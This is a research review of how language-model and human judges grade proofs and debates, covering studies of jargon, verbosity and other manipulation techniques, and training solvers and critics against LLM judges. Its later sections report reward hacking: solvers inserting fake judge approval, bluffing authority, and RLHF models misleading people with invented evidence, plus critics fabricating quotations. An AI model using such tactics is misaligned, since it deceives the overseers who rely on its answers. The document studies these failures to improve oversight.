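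The most striking failures came from problems that asked for a proof of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 answered one of these, in abstract algebra, by falsely claiming that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain. K[x, y] is the set of all polynomials in x and y, such as 3x² + xy − 5. An ideal is a collection of these polynomials that contains the sum of any two members and the product of any member with any polynomial in K[x, y]. If K[x, y] were a principal ideal domain, every ideal would consist of the multiples of one polynomial.

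The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that contains both x and y. If this ideal consisted of the multiples of one polynomial, that polynomial would divide both x and y, so it would be a nonzero constant. But every polynomial is a multiple of a nonzero constant, including those with a constant term. So the ideal is not the set of multiples of any one polynomial, and the claim is false.

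The proof added that K[x, y] is "in fact, a unique factorization domain". This is true but weaker than the claim that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain, since many rings have unique factorization without being principal ideal domains. The remark makes the proof sound more technical without supporting the claim. The expert noticed both problems and gave the proof 0. Nearly every language-model judge gave 0.9 to proofs of this false statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured". The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required judges to grade only by a rubric written for the problem as posed.

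Gonzalez and colleagues also report that judges marked down solvers who spotted a false premise. One problem asked for a proof that a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point, is unique exactly when two conditions hold. One direction of this equivalence is false. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solution with a valid counterexample, deducting points because the solution refuted the statement instead of proving it.

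This example is weaker than it first appears. The solution replaced the false statement with another false one, that the second condition alone is equivalent to uniqueness, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted it. When GPT-5 Pro made the same replacement, a human expert called it wrong and scored the solution 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore probably too generous overall, even though it penalized the one thing the solver got right.

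Judges sometimes gave credit when there was no proof. Some solvers timed out and returned only the restated problem and an error message. Experts gave these responses 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "the correct problem context and formatting". These scores are below passing but would still count as rewards if a developer used them in training.

### Errors in both directions

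Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested automated judges on 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 contest problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, a list of the steps that earn or lose points. Two experts scoring the same proof came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The best automated judge, ProofGrader, gives o3 a correct solution and the marking scheme, then takes the median score from five runs. It came within a point of the experts 77.7% of the time.

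ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point above the expert score and 12.2% more than a point below it. To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs missed the expert score by two points or more. One cause of high scores was "overtrust in sophisticated but incorrect frameworks". For instance, Gemini built an elaborate argument around a height function in its solution to a 2023 Asian Pacific olympiad problem, but never checked that the paths do not cross, which the proof requires. ProofGrader also gave high scores to proofs that had all the sections and lemmas in the marking scheme but rested on a false central claim.

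ProofGrader gave some correct proofs low scores because the solver had first tried a wrong approach, then abandoned it and started again. It also gave a geometry proof a low score because a mislabeled point led it to treat a long series of later steps as unproven.

### Hall's theorem on the wrong graph

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to lower the score by a particular number of points. They tested 20 models as judges and measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme, and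 none exceeded 0.53 without them.

In the sixth problem, people share cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each person values the cupcakes differently, but each can cut the circle into as many runs of neighboring cupcakes as there are people, with every run worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets cupcakes worth at least 1 to them.

A correct proof takes one person's cut and draws a graph that links each person to every run worth at least 1 to them. By Hall's theorem, everyone can have a different run exactly when every group of people is collectively linked to at least as many runs as there are people in the group. If some group fails this test, the proof sets part of the circle aside and repeats the argument on the rest.

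The flawed proof links people to single cupcakes. Suppose there are two people and four cupcakes, and each person values every cupcake at one half. Either person can cut the circle into two pairs worth 1 each. The correct graph links both people to both pairs, so each can have a pair. The flawed graph has no links, because no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone. Hall's theorem is still true, but applying it to this graph isn't useful.

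Experts gave the proof 0 out of 7. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the marking scheme, scored it 16 times, and its most common score was 6. It deducted points for the definition of the graph but gave full marks for using Hall's theorem and for reducing the problem to a smaller one. Adding up points in this way treats each step as if the others were correct, so a broken first step loses only its own points. The false proof that 2 = 1 would get five out of six by the same method. But the steps of a proof depend on one another, so one broken step can make the whole proof worth zero.

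Smaller models gave credit for flawed work even when they had identified the mistake. With the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini wrote that the use of Hall's theorem "relies on the erroneous graph formulation" but still gave it partial credit. Its scores averaged 5.62 with the scheme and 0.75 without it. Kimi K2.5 gave a worthless solution to the same problem full marks in all 16 attempts with the scheme, but its scores averaged 0.69 without it.

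Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases because the gaps were unusually large. Across all 48 solutions, the marking scheme raised Kimi K2.5's average error from 1.88 to 2.23 points and GPT-5 mini's from 1.77 to 1.92. Most larger models did better with the scheme.

### Impressed by form, or unable to find the error

A judge may pass a flawed proof because it is polished, or because the judge misses the error and would have passed the same argument in plain prose. The best way to separate these explanations would be to keep the error fixed and change only the presentation. None of the three studies did this, but they offer indirect evidence.

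Gonzalez and colleagues compared each judge's scores with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the code for typesetting mathematics. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, so density accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either judge's scores. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.036, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were closest to the experts', so denser proofs were probably not much better, and the other two judges may have given a little credit for appearance.

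Ma and colleagues looked at the 20 proofs on which o3's scores changed most when it received the correct solution and marking scheme. Sixteen of them combined sophisticated presentation with basic errors in logic. But proofs by strong models usually look sophisticated, and the study doesn't report how common this was among the other proofs.

The evidence that judges miss errors is stronger than the evidence that formal style sways them. On its own, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average. This excess disappeared when o3 also had the correct solution and marking scheme, which describe the mathematics and not the style. Without this material, o3 scored weak proofs 1.7 points higher than with it, but good proofs 0.8 points lower. A judge impressed by form should have overrated the good proofs too, so the pattern looks more like a reduced ability to tell good proofs from weak ones. Ma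 and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared problems that o3 could not solve with problems that it could.

Sometimes the judge found the error but didn't lower the score enough, as in the Hall's theorem example. When Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write out an analysis, the judges often identified a serious flaw in a proof and then passed it anyway. Overall, the data suggest that strong judges go wrong mainly by missing errors or underestimating their consequences. Being impressed by form seems to be a smaller effect, and the clearest signs of it come from weaker judges.

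### What reduced the errors

Extra material helped all six judges that Ma and colleagues tested. The table shows how far each judge's scores were from the experts' on average, in points out of seven.

| Judge | Proof only | With correct solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
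| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme's benefit is partly an artifact, because the experts had used the same scheme. When o3 instead received the correct solution and a newly generated scheme, its average error was 1.16 or 1.20 points, depending on which model wrote the scheme. This improved on the correct solution alone by less than half as much as the experts' scheme had.

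Stricter instructions helped some judges. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the marking scheme literally reduced its average error from 1.34 to 1.23 points, but the same instruction made o3 too harsh and raised its error from 0.96 to 1.10. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation. With it, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted fewer flawed proofs (34.4% instead of 38.0%) but also failed more sound ones (11.0% instead of 8.7%). Its d′, which measures how well it separates sound proofs from flawed ones, hardly changed (1.67 to 1.63), so the rubric mostly raised its threshold for accepting a proof. Some of the extra failures may be correct under the new rubric, since the experts had graded without that restriction.

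Combining repeated attempts did little to improve grading. Taking the median of five runs reduced o3's error from 0.98 to 0.93 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, a majority vote over 16 attempts was no better than a single attempt, because voting can only cancel mistakes that vary between attempts, and the attempts agreed with one another on 38 of 48 proofs.

Ospanov and colleagues had more success with MABGrader, in which the model writes the best case it can for each score from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each case is, checking the promising ones more often. For the flawed cupcake proof, the model explained in its case for 0 that Hall's theorem was meaningless on that graph, while in its case for 6 it had to claim that the solver had silently corrected the definition. MABGrader gave the proof a 0. Across the 48 proofs, it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average error from 1.66 to 1.28 points and its average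 overscoring from 1.35 to 0.34.

Part of this gain may come from a stricter threshold, because MABGrader chooses the lowest score when several cases tie. The researchers also tuned one of MABGrader's settings on the same 48 proofs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MABGrader agreed with the experts no better than a majority vote did.

Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on artificially flawed proofs and tested them on the proofs from Ma and colleagues, using the marking schemes. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for the 9-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average overscoring also fell from 1.11 points to 0.15.

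Even strong models remain unreliable judges of difficult proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with experts on whether a proof should pass about 82% of the time. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) found that leading models still missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and that the models best at writing proofs were not necessarily the best at checking them. Models released since then are better at mathematics, but that alone doesn't show that they are better at judging proofs.

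A proof checker such as Lean is unaffected by a proof's style. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so impressive vocabulary would not get the claim about K[x, y] accepted. None of the three studies measured how much Lean would reduce errors. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using it partly because a model can formalize a different or weaker statement and prove that instead. If a translation replaced K[x, y] with K[x], the polynomials in one variable, the claim would become true and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

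Lean can't check whether a study was ever carried out, and fabricated research papers have also won acceptance from language-model reviewers.

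## Jargon in AI debates judged by people

Most disputes can't be settled by a proof checker, so someone has to read two accounts of the same facts and decide which to believe. Liu and colleagues tested whether jargon changes that decision when the judges are people. Their experiment is the closest test so far of whether technical language helps a debater who defends a wrong answer, because an opponent argues the other side and the researchers know who is right.

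Liu and colleagues started with four short detective stories from a puzzle website. Each story has a known culprit, and the site publishes how many readers thought each suspect guilty or innocent. They used these votes to pick the most suspicious innocent person as the culprit's rival. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a rich hostess forgets a necklace on her bed during a cocktail party. The marks of Fiona Duncan's pointed heels in the bedroom carpet identify her as the thief. Her rival is Colonel Barrow, who visited a restroom from which the necklace was visible and wore a baggy suit with large pockets.

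Language models then wrote debates in which one speaker accused the culprit and the other accused the rival. Over six turns, both speakers retold the story, made their cases, and then replied to each other. The judges read the debate, which was 600 to 830 words long, but not the story.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one speaker used a manipulative technique: jargon, verbosity, logical fallacies or anchoring (treating one early fact as the reference point for everything that follows). Either the culprit's accuser or the rival's accuser used the technique, and each pairing of technique and speaker had two versions. There were 68 debates in all.

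In the specification Liu and colleagues gave the language model, a debater using jargon "systematically re-encodes ordinary facts as legalistic, forensic, or technical constructs". One of its examples turns a witness's mistake about time into "a localized temporal inconsistency". In the necklace case, the colonel's big pockets might become a garment with significant concealment capacity. The facts, sentence order and conclusion had to stay the same, so this is technical dressing in the strict sense. The verbose debater, however, also received a second reason with its own facts, so a judge who preferred that debater may have been responding to better evidence.

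Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people in 35 countries through Prolific, an online research panel. They dropped two who could not say what the story was about and 29 who read implausibly fast, which left 369. Each person judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the speaker who accused the real culprit.

### How far the verdicts moved

To combine all the debates, Liu and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether a judge picks speaker A, who always spoke first. If P is the probability of that, the equation is

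log[P / (1 − P)] = α + βX

X is +1 when speaker A uses the technique, −1 when speaker B does, and 0 when neither does. The constant α measures how much judges favor the first speaker regardless of the technique, and β measures how much the technique shifts judges toward the speaker who uses it. Because X changes sign with the speaker, the same β applies to both.

Across all four techniques, α was 0.448 and β was 0.366 in log-odds, which gives speaker A a 69.3% chance of winning when A uses the technique and a 52.0% chance when B does. This gap counts the technique's effect twice, because moving the technique from B to A takes an advantage from B and gives it to A. Half the gap is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002).

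| Technique | Judges | Shift toward the speaker using it, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Anchoring | 74 | about 9 | 5.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 |

The interval for jargon alone runs from −3.9 to 17.8 (p = .20), so the experiment does not establish that jargon had any effect. A good chance of detecting a 7.2-point shift would require about 340 judges for jargon alone, nearly as many as took part in the whole study. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the four techniques differed in strength (p = .96), but the standard errors are so large that the techniques could have differed a good deal. The pooled 8.6 points should not be read as the effect of jargon, because one of the other techniques added evidence and another changed the reasoning.

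The intervals are also somewhat too narrow for generalizing to other stories. The calculation treats the verdicts of the 75 people who judged jargon as independent, but those verdicts covered only 16 debates about four stories, and another four stories could give a different result.

Judges picked the first speaker in 70.8% of plain debates, 66.9% of debates where the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% of those where the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% is uncertain by about ten points either way. Taken at face value, it would mean that the techniques did not help first speakers but gained second speakers 21 points. The 8.6-point estimate comes almost entirely from comparing manipulated debates with one another, and it is an average over the two speaking positions.

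Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser opened the debate and 41% when the rival's accuser did. In their list of debates, however, the culprit's accuser always opens in two of the stories and never in the other two, so the stories where the culprit's accuser opens may have been easier. This imbalance does not bias the estimates for the techniques, because both speakers used each technique equally often within each story.

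### The culprit's accuser and the rival's accuser

If jargon mainly helps a weak case, the rival's accuser should gain more from it than the culprit's accuser. Liu and colleagues do not report the two gains separately, but they can be estimated from the published totals for all four techniques combined. Of the 297 judges who saw a manipulated debate, 174 picked the speaker using the technique and 153 picked the culprit's accuser. Since each side used the technique in about half the debates, the culprit's accuser must have won about 60% of the time when using a technique and about 43% when the opponent used one. In plain debates, the culprit's accuser won 51% of the time. Using a technique therefore added about 9 percentage points for the culprit's accuser and about 8 for the rival's accuser.

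So there is no sign that the techniques favored the wrong side, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two gains is uncertain by about 25 points in either direction. The extra benefit for emptier explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo found could easily fall within that range. Liu and colleagues have released the judges' responses, which would allow the same calculation for jargon alone, but with fewer than 40 judges per side the result would be even less certain.

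Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance in a much larger experiment, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with one language model, which argued either for or against it. The models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it. Telling a model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. A rule about content can thus hurt the false side in particular. If jargon helps both sides equally, a rule against it can't do that, and would only stop one side from gaining an advantage by using it alone.

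With an equal gain for both sides, the effect of jargon on accuracy can be calculated for judges who start at different levels of accuracy, because β acts on the log-odds. The table uses the estimate for jargon alone, β = 0.304.

| Accuracy with plain debates | Only the wrong side uses jargon | Only the right side does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 76.0% | 70% |
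| 90% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 90% |

When judges are right 70% of the time, they give 67 more wrong verdicts per thousand debates if only the wrong side uses jargon. If the only side using jargon is equally likely to be right or wrong, accuracy averages 69.7%, almost the same as without jargon. That is why overall accuracy in the experiment was 51% both with and without manipulation. A developer who checked only average accuracy would conclude that the techniques were harmless, even though they had changed who won.

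The equation assumes the cancellation shown in the last column. Liu and colleagues ran no debates in which both speakers used a technique, so nobody has observed it. The cancellation also requires both sides to gain equally. If jargon added 0.5 in log-odds to the wrong side and 0.1 to the right side, judges who start at 70% would fall to 61% when both used it, so the right side could not restore the balance by copying its opponent. Even with equal gains, an honest debater who prefers plain words would be at a disadvantage against an opponent who uses jargon.

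### Six language models as a filter

Liu and colleagues used language models to select the debates that people judged. They showed six models the plain and manipulated versions of each debate and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the speaker using the technique and none moved away. Both speakers also had to receive at least 27 out of 30 for debating quality from a language-model judge. The table shows how many of the six models picked the culprit's accuser in the plain and manipulated versions of the jargon debates that passed.

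| Story | Plain | Culprit's accuser uses jargon | Rival's accuser uses jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 3 | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 5 | 6, 6 | 4, 0 |

The models were right 54% of the time on the plain debates, 73% when the culprit's accuser used jargon and 25% when the rival's accuser did. These shifts are larger than the 7.2 points for people, but the filter produced much of the difference. In 48 cases a model had not already picked the speaker who would use jargon, and in 23 of these it switched. Each of the 16 debates needed at least one switch to pass the filter, so 16 of the 23 switches were guaranteed. Five of the remaining seven came from two debates, and four of those came from a single version of the trophy story, in which all five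 models that had been right switched.

GPT-5.4 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash each switched in five of their eight chances, and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in two. Eight chances per model are too few to rank them.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people or models are easier to sway. Liu and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the two would differ, then dropped it as less central than the size of the effects. The filter would have biased the comparison anyway, because it required the models to move in the expected direction but did not require this of people.

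The filter may also have inflated the effect on people. If people and models respond to similar wording, debates that have already moved a model will move people more than jargon usually does. The size of this inflation is hard to guess, because a single model can change its verdict arbitrarily, and a filter that picks up such changes does little to select persuasive wording. But a debater trying to win would also keep the wording that works and drop the rest. The filtered debates may therefore fairly represent what a judge would face from a determined debater, while overstating the effect of jargon used out of habit.

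### Noticing the manipulation

After giving a verdict, the judges rated how noticeable any biased debating was. Judges who noticed any then said which speaker seemed more biased and what kind of behavior they had seen.

| Debates | Reported some bias | Named the right speaker | Named the right technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49% | | |
| Jargon | 49% | 28% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 61% | 35% | 21% |
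| All manipulated | 55% | 30% | 11% |

Judges reported bias in jargon debates about as often as in debates that contained none. Only six of the 75 identified jargon as the technique, though the questionnaire listed it in plain words as an option.

The 30% of judges who correctly named the more biased speaker sided with that speaker 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a bias may lead people to discount the argument. The 48% figure is consistent with this, since it is about what one would expect from judges the technique did not affect. But the judges filled in the questionnaire after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a speaker are probably more inclined to call that speaker biased. A judge who voted against the colonel's accuser because of the heel marks, and then called the accuser more biased,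 would count as having recognized the technique. Some of the gap must come from this, but the experiment can't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to point out the jargon to a randomly chosen half of the judges before they vote.

Other results also cast doubt on whether recognizing the technique protects judges. Familiarity with the particular technique made no difference to how often judges followed it. People who reported bias, without necessarily identifying its source, followed the technique slightly more often than those who reported none (63% against 53%), though the gap could be chance. Those who named the right speaker were no better at identifying the culprit (52% against 51%), as expected, since the speaker using jargon was telling the truth half the time. Distrusting a speaker for using jargon would therefore be as much of a mistake as trusting one for it. Translating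 the argument into plain words and judging what remains is more useful.

Judges also seem to have had little insight into what persuaded them. Among those who explained their verdicts, the ones who relied on physical evidence such as the heel marks were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, but much of this gap came from the necklace story. They still sided with the speaker using a technique in 69% of manipulated debates. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, describes a similar lack of awareness outside debate. In that study, 86% of participants followed advice from Anthropic's model Claude, and few acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

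Confidence didn't help identify reliable verdicts either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and each extra point on the seven-point confidence scale raised the odds of siding with the manipulative speaker by 19%, though this is barely distinguishable from chance. In Carro and colleagues' debates on science and technology, by contrast, accuracy rose from 61% for all judges to 74% for those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. Discarding unsure verdicts may therefore work well in ordinary debates but poorly when a speaker is trying to manipulate the judge.

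### From detective stories to technical subjects

When a debate is about a detective story, judges can translate the jargon themselves. They can see that "concealment capacity" means big pockets and decide whether big pockets prove much. A layperson can't do this with eigenstates or forgetful functors, which is a reason to expect jargon to have a larger effect in technical subjects.

Some early debates about physics support that expectation. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they organized at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and the other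 a worse one. In the free-form debates, even very smart judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the right answer.

The dishonest debater relied mainly on vagueness. When the judge doesn't know a concept, a speaker can use its name loosely and later claim to have meant whatever is convenient. In the ice-cube debate, for instance, "displaced volume" properly means the volume of the part under water. Someone arguing that the water level falls could use the term for the volume of the whole cube, bubble included, which does shrink as the ice melts, and return to the proper meaning when challenged. The debater with the right answer has no use for this trick, so technical terms would favor the wrong side even when both debaters use them.

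Barnes and colleagues responded by adding a form of cross-examination. A debater can question several copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate with each other, and the debater can quote inconsistent answers to the judge. The researchers report that this seemed to help but give no figures. Their account is based on watching debates rather than counting verdicts, and the disputed terms were necessary to the physics, so it doesn't measure how unnecessary jargon affects judges.

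Other features of the detective debates probably made jargon seem more effective than it would be in a real debate. Most importantly, the opponent never got to answer it. To keep the content fixed, Liu and colleagues had each speaker reply to a set summary of the other's accusation and told the language model not to use the opponent's actual wording. No speaker could point out that "concealment capacity" just meant pockets. That is the obvious reply in a real debate, and much of the case for debate depends on the opponent being able to make it. In a technical subject, an opponent can also cite a textbook, or the judge can look up a term.

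The judges were also right only 51% of the time after reading a plain debate, about the same as guessing, and a small influence changes the most verdicts when judges are undecided. With the same β, jargon on the wrong side lowers accuracy by 7.5 points when it starts at 50%, but by only 3.1 when it starts at 90%. Lay judges can do better than chance on subjects that require some science. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people who read AI debates about COVID-19 and climate change judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. Carro and colleagues' judges reached 57.6% on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. Many of their questions depended on plain facts, like whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, which are hard to obscure with jargon.

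The understatement probably matters more than the overstatement when the dispute is about an inference that the judge can't follow in any wording, as with the ice cube. When the dispute is about a fact that fits in a sentence, an opponent who is free to state it should remove most of the advantage of jargon. Researchers could test both cases by giving jargon to one side of a physics debate at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories, and letting the other side reply to the actual words.

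## What models learn when trained to convince a language-model judge

The speakers in the detective debates used jargon because Liu and colleagues told a language model to write it. A model trained to convince a judge gets no such instruction, but if superfluous equations or jargon win votes, it should still learn to use them more often. Several groups have trained or selected models this way and described the tactics that emerged.

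### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Making debaters more persuasive can make the judge more accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, held debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They made the debaters more persuasive by best-of-N selection, generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like most. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the opponent. In consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. With the most persuasive models, language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after consultancy. People were right 88% and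 78% of the time.

Two rules limited persuasion in these debates. Each argument could have at most 150 words, because language-model judges favored longer ones. A program also marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and judges were told to trust only those. A debater with a wrong answer could still quote selectively but could not get an invented passage verified. Disputes about physics or mathematics often have no such text to check, so the result may not carry over to them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went beyond selection and trained debaters against copies of themselves, which also made judges more accurate.

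Training for approval with no opponent had the opposite effect on human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

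The models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. Their programs also became harder to read. This resembles the use of technical jargon, since obscure code discourages checking, but the reward can't have encouraged obscurity directly, because for programs it depended only on passing the two simplest tests. The obscurity was probably a by-product of writing code that passes easy tests without solving the problem.

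Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, tested this on programming problems. When they selected the solutions a judge liked best from up to 20 candidates, the judge's approval rose and accuracy fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution removed this effect, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques brought a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment covered only ten problems.

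### A solver alone with the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this with full reinforcement learning, using the voting scheme described in the first section. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and the judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but in the main experiments they used it only for measurement.

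They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the right answers it accepts (TP), the wrong answers it rejects (TN), the wrong answers it accepts (FP) and the right answers it rejects (FN):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1 and a judge who guesses has an MCC of 0. The hypothetical judge from the first section, who rejects 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, scores 0.50 when half the answers are wrong. Dressing that lowers the acceptance threshold reduces this to 0.46, and dressing that makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart reduces it to 0.30. So when MCC falls, the judge is making worse decisions, but either change could be responsible.

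When the solver trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy rose and then declined. The solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declare a problem flawed. Its most common trick was to add remarks in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

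One of these solutions was to a problem in which a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in that order, during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver correctly noted that any of letters 1 to 7 may remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets, but then assumed that letter 9 always arrives next, so that each set produces only one order. If letters 2 and 5 remain, however, the secretary could type 9, 5, 2 or 5, 9, 2 or 5, 2, 9, or just 5, 2 if letter 9 was finished before lunch. Counting all the cases gives 704.

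After reaching 128, the solver kept writing. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in this version of the training. It also added approving comments attributed to the judge and predicted an "easy win". The real judge accepted the answer, but its explanation said letter 9 was typed last. The solver had it typed first, so the judge cannot have been following the solution closely.

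Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on any problem. A solver rewarded from the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

Kenton and colleagues had the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, hoping that each would be easy to check, but accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. Reward hacking also began sooner when the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one.

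In one test, a solver was instructed to hide an error in a solution that would "appear rigorous, legible, and complete". During training, it went back to solving problems correctly despite the instruction, and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions. This was probably because correct solutions won the judge's vote more reliably than deliberate pseudo-rigor, at least early on.

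### What the critic prevented

Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge's MCC stable for much longer. The table shows the solver's best accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

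With a critic present, the solver did not develop the tricks it had used when the judge worked alone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues do not have a detailed explanation of why the judge remained reliable, but the critic at least gave it a reason to examine the solution.

Some critiques exposed real errors, as debate is meant to do. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a condition on the numbers and assumed that the extreme case allowed by the condition could occur. Within a 100-word limit, the critic objected that the three numbers would have to be the roots of a cubic equation that has only one real root in the extreme case. The objection is technical, but it is correct and enough to refute the solution. The solver's answer was about 15.86, while the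 true minimum is about 15.97. The judge correctly ruled against the solver.

### What the critic learned

The critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is correct. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when it was told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct work. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

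One such attempt looked like a logical refutation. The solver had correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic alleged an "incorrect and contradictory use of the condition" for such a sequence, although the solver had dealt with the special case in question. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

Weakening the judge made bluffing far more effective. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, even though the solver added bold text and accusations of its own. By contrast, Elasky and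 colleagues found that in debates without training, later replies neither helped nor hurt, and most of the benefit came from the critic's opening verdict.

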